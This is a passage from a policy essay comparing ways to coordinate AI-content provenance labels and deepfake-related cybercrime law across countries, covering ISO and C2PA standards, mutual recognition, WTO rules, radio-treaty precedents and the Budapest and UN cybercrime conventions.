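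An ISO standard is voluntary until a government or a contract makes it binding. Such a standard would describe how to write and check a signature, but each country could choose whose signatures to accept. A Chinese platform and a European one could read the same manifest correctly but disagree about whether to trust it.

The ITU, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, also run a joint project called the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration. It published its first two papers in July 2025. The technical paper was a review of existing standards for gaps, with the standards sorted into five groups, including provenance and watermarking. The other paper, according to the ITU, contained checklists and a table of options to help regulators decide what to regulate and how strictly. In 2026 the project updated the technical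 paper and published a survey of laws in different regions. The project's chair, Alessandra Sala, writes in *Building trust in AI-generated media* that the survey helps show where those laws are beginning to converge.

The project does not write the rules itself, and the ITU lacks the authority here that it has under the Radio Regulations. The project's main value may be its participants. They include C2PA, WITNESS and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, according to Tech.eu's *Geneva sets standards for trust in the age of AI*. Engineers from the two systems could use the project to agree on a table that matches the Chinese metadata fields to C2PA's, and no government would have to sign it.

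The EU code sets a nearer deadline for a related problem. Someone who finds a suspicious picture now has to try every company's checker in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must either use a shared industry standard to send a query to the right company's checker or put a readable marker in each file that names the checker to use. A Chinese company that has not signed the code need not add the marker, but it could do so voluntarily.

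### Mutual recognition and trade rules

Under mutual recognition, two governments keep their own rules but accept each other's checks. The EU and the United States have such an agreement for telecommunications equipment that lets an approved American laboratory test a product against European requirements. The same approach could work for labels. An approved Chinese laboratory could certify that an app's European version adds the marks the EU requires, and the company would not need a second test in Europe.

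The EU would find it harder to accept the Chinese label itself as equivalent to its own, because the Chinese rules do not require a signature. California is a more likely partner. Only the US federal government can make treaties, but EU and Californian regulators could say informally that they will accept the same technical evidence.

The EU already uses mutual recognition for electronic signatures. Each member state keeps a list of approved signature companies, and the others must accept them. Governments could likewise recognise one another's lists of news organisations or camera makers without having to agree on a single list. But each government would then be vouching for signers that another had chosen. If governments made these agreements in pairs, four would need six agreements and thirty would need 435, so a common standard becomes more attractive as more countries join.

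Trade law puts some pressure on countries to adopt common standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical rules for products on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A rule that follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If ISO's standard becomes the accepted one for cameras, a country that demands an incompatible format will have to explain why.

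The agreement covers only goods, however. Ajunwa and Chang argue in *Governing A.I. Across Borders* (2026) that AI systems probably count as services and that governments should extend the agreement to them. For now, it would help a camera maker facing California's 2028 rules more than a company that sells an online video generator. A dispute would also be slow. The organisation's appeals body has been unable to hear new cases since 2019, so a government that loses can block the result by appealing.

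Ajunwa and Chang also warn that without a common baseline, the least restrictive country "effectively sets global standards". This is true for people who want to avoid marks, since they can choose a tool from a country without a labelling law. It is less true of large companies, which often find it cheaper to build one product that meets the strictest rules they face. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, writes that Google has worked on SynthID with Apple, NVIDIA, OpenAI and the South Korean company Kakao, among others. European law gives all of them a reason to continue this work, though it is not the only reason for it.

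### The radio precedent

Radio equipment works across borders because states agreed on a few technical matters and left the rest to national law. A ship licensed by its flag state can use the same distress frequencies everywhere. Inspectors in a foreign port may ask to see its radio licence, but they don't issue a new one.

Governments can agree to recognise one another's approvals without a treaty. In the 1990s companies planned satellite phones that would work in almost any country, but travellers risked having them confiscated at the border. In 1997 governments, satellite operators and manufacturers signed a voluntary memorandum under the ITU's auspices. Approved phones carried a common mark, and participating governments were to accept one another's approvals and let visitors bring the phones in. Each government kept control over whether people could use even approved phones on its territory,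 and India still arrests travellers who bring in satellite phones without permission.

States have also managed without a common standard. At a 1966 meeting in Oslo, the ITU's radio committee failed to agree on one colour television system for Europe. Most of Western Europe adopted the German system, PAL, while France and the Soviet bloc used the French one, SECAM. Manufacturers responded by making sets that could decode both, and many East Germans had PAL decoders fitted to watch West German programmes in colour.

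The television case is encouraging for labels because software that reads two formats costs far less than a second decoder did in 1970. But East Germans paid for the decoder because they could see that the colour was missing. A viewer in Hamburg won't notice a missing Chinese label, so she won't demand software that reads it. A law has to create that demand, as California's will from January by making large platforms look for marks. If the EU and India imposed a similar duty naming the same formats, the video from Chengdu would be more likely to keep its label, though each government would still decide which content needed one.

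### Could a shared label help governments trace users?

A common format would also make it easier for a government to find out who made a file. China's hidden label includes a code for the company and a number for the content. Platforms add their own numbers, so a file downloaded from one platform and shared elsewhere can still be traced to the first post. Chinese users generally have to register with their real identity. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the company must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Indian lawyers writing on Mondaq list reduced anonymity and increased traceability among the effects of their country's rules.

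California also requires a unique identifier, so the format alone is not the problem. A Californian company that keeps records can match this identifier to an account, and a court can order it to do so. But Californian law bars companies from collecting more personal information through their checking tools than the law requires, and the tools may not reveal personal information found in a file unless the person consents. The EU code also discourages signatories from adding privacy-sensitive details and suggests keeping any necessary ones separate from the AI mark.

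Defenders of a shared format can therefore reply that police who want a user's name still need the company's records. This answers much of the objection, but an identifier makes those records easier to request. Police who found an anonymous AI-made cartoon of their president could read the identifier to learn which company to approach and which record to request, instead of asking every company that might have produced it. The procedures for obtaining evidence abroad would still protect a user whose company was in a country willing to refuse the request, but not a user whose company was in the same country as the police.

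WITNESS describes three ways provenance systems can harm people: governments misuse the rules, someone takes control of the underlying system, or companies build it badly. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS said in Geneva in July that "authenticity infrastructure cannot become surveillance infrastructure." Her colleague Jacobo Castellanos argued that new forms of governance, which people spend the least time on, might do more than technical fixes.

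A format can still limit the damage if its compulsory part is small. A viewer needs to know that AI made or altered a file, and a checker needs to know which company's mark it is reading. Neither needs a unique number for each file. If ISO's members made these numbers optional, a government could still require them at home, but a generator company elsewhere could comply with the standard without adding them. California would have to amend its law to allow this, and China would have little reason to amend its own. The two could still share the part of the label that identifies a video as AI-made, which is what the people in Hamburg needed.

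## A treaty among like-minded states, a universal treaty or a technical standard

Engineers can agree on a label format without waiting for parliaments, but a common criminal offence or a duty to hand over evidence normally needs a treaty. Governments that want a treaty must decide whom to invite. A small group can usually agree on more, but a worldwide treaty covers more of the countries where offenders live.

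### Membership, speed and revision

| Treaty | Members | Entry into force | How states change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | 82 parties | 2004, after five ratifications | Every party must accept an amendment, so they use optional protocols |
| UN Cybercrime Convention | 96 signatories | Three ratifications of the 40 needed | Amendments from five years after entry into force; protocols once there are 60 parties |
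| AI Framework Convention | 20 signatories | One ratification of the five needed, as of June 2026 | Every party must accept an amendment |
| Radio Regulations | 194 states | In force | A world conference revises them about every four years |

The Budapest Convention needed only five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it did so within three years of opening for signature. Council of Europe lists show that 11 countries had joined by the end of 2005, 30 by 2010, 47 by 2015 and 66 by 2021. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd in May 2026. Membership is selective, since a single party can block an invitation to a country outside Europe, and the Council first examines the country's laws and human rights safeguards.

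The convention has influenced many more countries than have joined it. By December 2025, 164 states, twice the number of parties, had used it as a guide or source for their own laws, according to the Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding*. However, the Council has an interest in a high count, and a government can copy the offences without the safeguards.

The UN Cybercrime Convention needs forty ratifications to enter into force, eight times as many as the Budapest Convention did. Propp expects national ratification to move slowly, but the slow start may not be a good guide to how many states eventually join. The UN's treaty against organised crime, which opened in 2000, also needed forty ratifications. It got them in under three years and now has 192 parties.

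The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The EU signed it the same day but did not ratify it until 15 May 2026, although it had already passed the AI Act, through which it will apply the treaty to companies. No one else had ratified by June, according to the Council of Europe. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from the Council's member states, and the EU is not a member state.

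Article 8 of the AI treaty requires parties to have transparency measures, including for identifying AI-generated content. But each party chooses whether to apply the treaty's principles to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. This flexibility made it easier for the United States to sign, but it also shows that a treaty among broadly like-minded states can have weak obligations too.

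The radio treaties combine nearly universal membership with frequent revision. A state that joins the ITU accepts the Radio Regulations, and the changes that delegates agreed in late 2023 took effect on 1 January 2025. Under the ITU's constitution, a state that does not say within three years whether it accepts a revision is treated as having accepted it, whereas under the crime treaties a state that says nothing is not bound.

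States tolerate this rule because the changes are mostly technical and a government that dislikes one can attach a reservation. The method failed on a different subject in 2012, when the ITU held a conference in Dubai to revise its other worldwide rulebook, the International Telecommunication Regulations, which deals with telephone and data traffic between countries. The new text had clauses on network security and unwanted bulk messages, and some governments feared that others would use them to justify controlling content. Eighty-nine states signed, while 55, including the United States and Britain, did not. The 1988 version still applies between those that refused and the rest.

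### Why there are two cybercrime treaties

Only four countries from outside the Council of Europe (the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa) helped to negotiate the Budapest Convention. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo cite the complaint that it was "in name and spirit a European convention". ORF Middle East, a research institute, says critics also thought it gave foreign investigators too much freedom to operate across borders. South Africa signed in 2001 but never ratified, partly because of concerns about sovereignty. It signed the UN convention on the day it opened for signature.

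Western governments answered these complaints by encouraging more countries to join the Budapest Convention and by opposing a universal treaty. Their opposition failed in December 2019, when the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to begin work on one. Western states also lost a vote on who would chair the negotiations, though Propp and Kennedy-Mayo judge that the Algerian ambassador who won was fair. Khasanova (2025), in *Cybercrime Negotiations*, traces how the United States rejected the project, campaigned against it, then bargained and finally accepted the text. If it had stayed away, Russia and its allies could have written the treaty without it.

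Each side needed the other. Western countries, above all the United States, hold much of the world's electronic evidence, so a treaty without them would have been of little use to investigators elsewhere. A treaty without Asian and African states would have added little to the Budapest Convention. Western governments wanted few offences and strong safeguards, while Russia, China and their supporters wanted many offences and more freedom for the state. Each side struck out much of what the other wanted, which left largely the wording that states had already accepted in the Budapest Convention in 2001.

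ORF Middle East's conclusion that states reached consensus on the UN cybercrime treaty by "diluting the existing principles" is only partly fair. Western governments wanted a short list of offences, because an extremism offence would have helped other governments pursue their critics. The treaty also goes beyond the Budapest Convention on grooming, intimate images and the recovery of stolen money.

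The UN convention did dilute the safeguards. The Budapest Convention requires "adequate protection" of human rights and names the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the subject. The UN convention refers only to each state's obligations under international human rights law, which made it easier to sign but harder to enforce. China has never ratified the Covenant, so naming it would have raised the question of whether China had to follow it.

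Reservations have weakened the UN treaty further. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam, the only states to have ratified, all refuse to let another party take them to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also rejects the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images, saying they contradict Islamic law and its national values. Two of these articles matter most for sexual deepfakes. Qatar may object to the implication that some consensual sexual images are lawful, and it probably does not want to tolerate the material these articles cover. It could still help other countries under its own stricter laws, but the treaty would not oblige it to make these acts crimes.

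Vietnam declared that it will implement the convention on the basis of separate cooperation agreements and reciprocity. Vietnamese officials may therefore want another agreement before they act on a foreign prosecutor's request.

### What the second treaty has cost and gained

Each party to a cybercrime treaty can ask any other for help, so the number of possible partnerships grows much faster than the membership. With *n* parties there are

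*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs. The Budapest Convention's 82 parties make 3,321 pairs. If all 193 UN members joined the UN convention, they would make 18,528, more than five times as many. A universal treaty could therefore do more good in total even if it helped each pair less.

But some pairs matter far more than others. Pairs that include the United States are especially valuable because of the companies there, though the United States has so far not signed the UN convention. A pair such as Russia and Ukraine is worth almost nothing, since neither will help the other.

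The UN treaty will mainly add new partners. Of the 76 signatories in the Dutch database in spring 2026, 33 also belong to the Budapest Convention. The other 43 include China, Cambodia and Thailand. *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime* (Lai, 2026) reports that Indonesia signed in September. France and Cambodia share no cybercrime treaty now, but once both ratify the UN convention, a French prosecutor could use it to pursue a Cambodian scam centre. France and Brazil could keep using the Budapest Convention between themselves, so the weaker UN treaty need not replace it.

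The rivalry may also have helped the Budapest Convention recruit members. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo credit Western encouragement with "considerable success" and note that more than ten countries joined during the UN negotiations. But the pace hardly changed. About 3.4 countries a year joined from 2011 to 2015, 3.2 a year from 2016 to 2021, and 3.6 a year since then. A better argument for the effect is that the pace held even though few European countries were left to recruit by 2022. All sixteen countries that have joined since then are outside Europe, and half are African.

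The drawbacks of a second cybercrime treaty are easier to see. Diplomats spent three years negotiating the UN convention, whose offences mostly repeat those in the older Budapest Convention. The UN convention will have its own conference and secretariat, while the committee that runs the Budapest system is short of money. A government that belongs to both treaties may also send a doubtful request under the one with weaker safeguards.

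The UN process has also given Russia and China a continuing opportunity to ask for more offences. According to Khasanova, the United States accepted the text partly so that it could resist "any efforts to enable misuse or abuse" through later protocols. It can argue its case in the drafting committee, which is open to all UN members, but it can vote on whether to adopt a protocol only if it becomes a party to the treaty. If attempts at consensus fail, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt a protocol. States can sign the treaty until 31 December 2026, according to the United Nations, and can still join by accession afterwards.

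### A trade tribunal for provenance

Ajunwa and Chang propose a worldwide provenance system built on existing organisations. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, would coordinate certification. Political messages and financial advertisements would need "immutable watermarks" and a complete record of their origin, while lower-risk or non-commercial content would face simpler rules. WIPO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) would jointly run a dispute body with three stages: technical mediation, binding arbitration and appeal. States could respond to serious violations with trade sanctions or by blocking the offending AI systems from international networks. Poorer countries would get more time to comply and lighter duties.

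The radio record supports penalties, since Italy produced a serious plan to end its interference only when it faced EU fines. A standing tribunal would also be harder to avoid than the ITU's ordinary arbitration, which a government can stall.

But sanctions work only if they hurt, and they did little to stop Russia's jamming. A small country also has little to threaten a large one with. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO complaint, filed in 2003, against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, of the $3.4 billion it had requested, and the two countries have still not settled. A small country would be in much the same position if it complained that an American image generator did not mark its images.

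The plan has other problems. No existing watermark is immutable. A complete record of origin for political messages would expose the anonymous speakers whom the human rights group WITNESS worries about. The WTO's appeals stage has not worked since the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The United States would also have to consent to the new body, as would China and India, because the WTO's 166 members normally decide by consensus.

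The most useful part of the proposal comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already on its list without asking every parliament to ratify the change, by vote as a last resort. Ajunwa and Chang want technical standards for provenance to change in a similar way. The Radio Regulations are further evidence that this can work, and it would suit watermarks because people keep learning to remove them. The Montreal Protocol also restricts trade with countries outside it. That was practical because a fairly small number of companies made the chemicals and shipped them in bulk, whereas customs officers can't stop someone from downloading an image generator.

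### A protocol to an existing treaty

A protocol can use the procedures of its parent treaty. The UN protocol now under discussion could cover political falsehood and much else, while a protocol to the Budapest Convention could add only the missing offence of sharing sexual deepfakes of adults without consent. Prosecutors could then rely on the convention's evidence procedures and, if the maximum sentence were at least a year, on its extradition rules.

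Because racist speech was in a separate protocol, adopted in 2003, the United States could join the main convention. But after 23 years only 38 of the convention's 82 parties had joined the protocol, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). A protocol on sexual deepfakes would probably attract more parties, since the United States already punishes sharing them under federal law and its constitutional objection to the racism protocol would not apply in the same way.

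Ratification would still take years. More than fifty countries have signed the Second Additional Protocol on evidence, but four and a half years after it opened, it still needs one more ratification to enter into force. In June 2026 delegates to the European Committee on Crime Problems blamed delays with such treaties on elections, changes of government and the need to coordinate with the European Commission. Opening a protocol for signature can be quicker. Ministers adopted one on recovering criminal assets in May 2026, and by the time the Council of Europe (2026) reported its opening, eight countries and the EU had signed.

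The Cybercrime Convention Committee can also act faster by issuing guidance notes, as it has done since 2012. These record the parties' common understanding of how the existing text applies to new conduct. The committee adopted one on election interference in 2019 and one on ransomware in 2022. A note on synthetic media could confirm that a cloned voice counts as inauthentic data under the forgery article, but it could not create the missing offence for nudified pictures of adults.

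The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers would have to adopt the text of a protocol, and a handful of states would have to ratify it. Germany and Britain have opposed any international instrument on deepfakes. Other states could go ahead without them, but the protocol would then leave out two of Europe's largest countries. United States participation would matter even more, because so many image generators and platforms are based there.

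### A non-binding recommendation

Most delegations that answered the Council of Europe's questionnaire could accept a recommendation on deepfakes, and the working group has chosen that form. Its main advantage is speed. The crime committee approved a draft recommendation on technology-facilitated violence against women in November 2025, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 4 March 2026 without any parliament having to ratify it.

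The Budapest Convention is the best evidence that states will copy a text that does not bind them. About half of the 164 states that have drawn on it are not parties. But many governments copied it while hoping to join or receive training, so a recommendation alone may attract fewer imitators. The Council of Europe had already recommended common computer crime laws in 1989. Eleven years later the Philippines, which was not a member, still had no law it could use to charge the creator of the ILOVEYOU worm. Countries with weak laws or little interest in foreign victims are the least likely to follow a recommendation.

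A recommendation also postpones some disagreements. In May 2026 the Council's foreign ministers asked its Secretary General for proposals for a legal instrument on foreign information manipulation, possibly a framework convention. In June Moldova supported such a convention and Austria wanted something binding. Germany preferred a recommendation and rejected any new criminal offences. France said a recommendation would be the right form if the text dealt with crime. Politically close governments can therefore agree that a problem is serious and still disagree about whether to accept binding rules.

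A Council of Europe treaty on deepfakes would need the agreement of only the Council's 46 member governments. Other countries could copy the text into their own laws, but doing so would not give a Portuguese prosecutor any right to an answer from the Brazilian authorities.

### Separate agreements on crime and provenance

Governments could instead deal with crime and provenance separately. They would cooperate against fraud, child abuse material and sexual deepfakes through the Budapest Convention and perhaps a narrow protocol, and use the UN convention to get evidence from countries outside the Budapest system. For provenance, they would use a common technical standard, such as the one C2PA has taken to ISO, and each decide who has to apply it and whose signatures to trust.

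The radio treaties are the strongest precedent for separating technical rules from rules on content. The ITU leaves most questions of content to national law, so the Soviet Union and the United States could agree on frequencies while they fought over broadcasts. The 2012 Dubai conference shows how quickly governments divide when technical rules seem to touch content. The Budapest Convention's drafters avoided such a division by moving racist speech into a separate protocol.

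A standard is also easier to adopt than a treaty. ISO normally approves one if at least two-thirds of the participating national bodies support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it, so no single country has a veto. China can vote for the format without accepting European rules on privacy or free speech, and engineers can revise it without a diplomatic conference.

The history of radio also counts against relying on a technical standard. Unlike a broadcaster that ignores the frequency plan, a company that leaves out a label may lose nothing, so a standard depends on laws that require labels, like those of the EU, California, China and India. Europe's split over colour television shows that countries can choose rival formats even when a common one would be cheaper.

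The AI Framework Convention could supply part of the missing legal duty, because it already requires parties to take measures on identifying AI-generated content without prescribing a format. Its parties could agree to recognise the ISO standard as one way of meeting that duty. States would first have to ratify the treaty, and neither China nor India has signed it.

This design leaves out political deepfakes, which worry many governments most. A common label would reveal only some of them, and national election laws would have to deal with the rest. A political-deepfake offence broad enough to satisfy Russia and China would drive away many of the states whose evidence investigators need, though the Council of Europe's members could still adopt a narrow one among themselves.

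Neither agreement needs everyone's consent. The criminal agreement would depend most on the Budapest parties, especially the United States. The provenance standard would depend on ISO's members, the companies that make generators and run platforms, and regulators in the largest markets. Either could go ahead if the other stalled, whereas a single treaty covering both would have to wait for the slower of the two negotiations.
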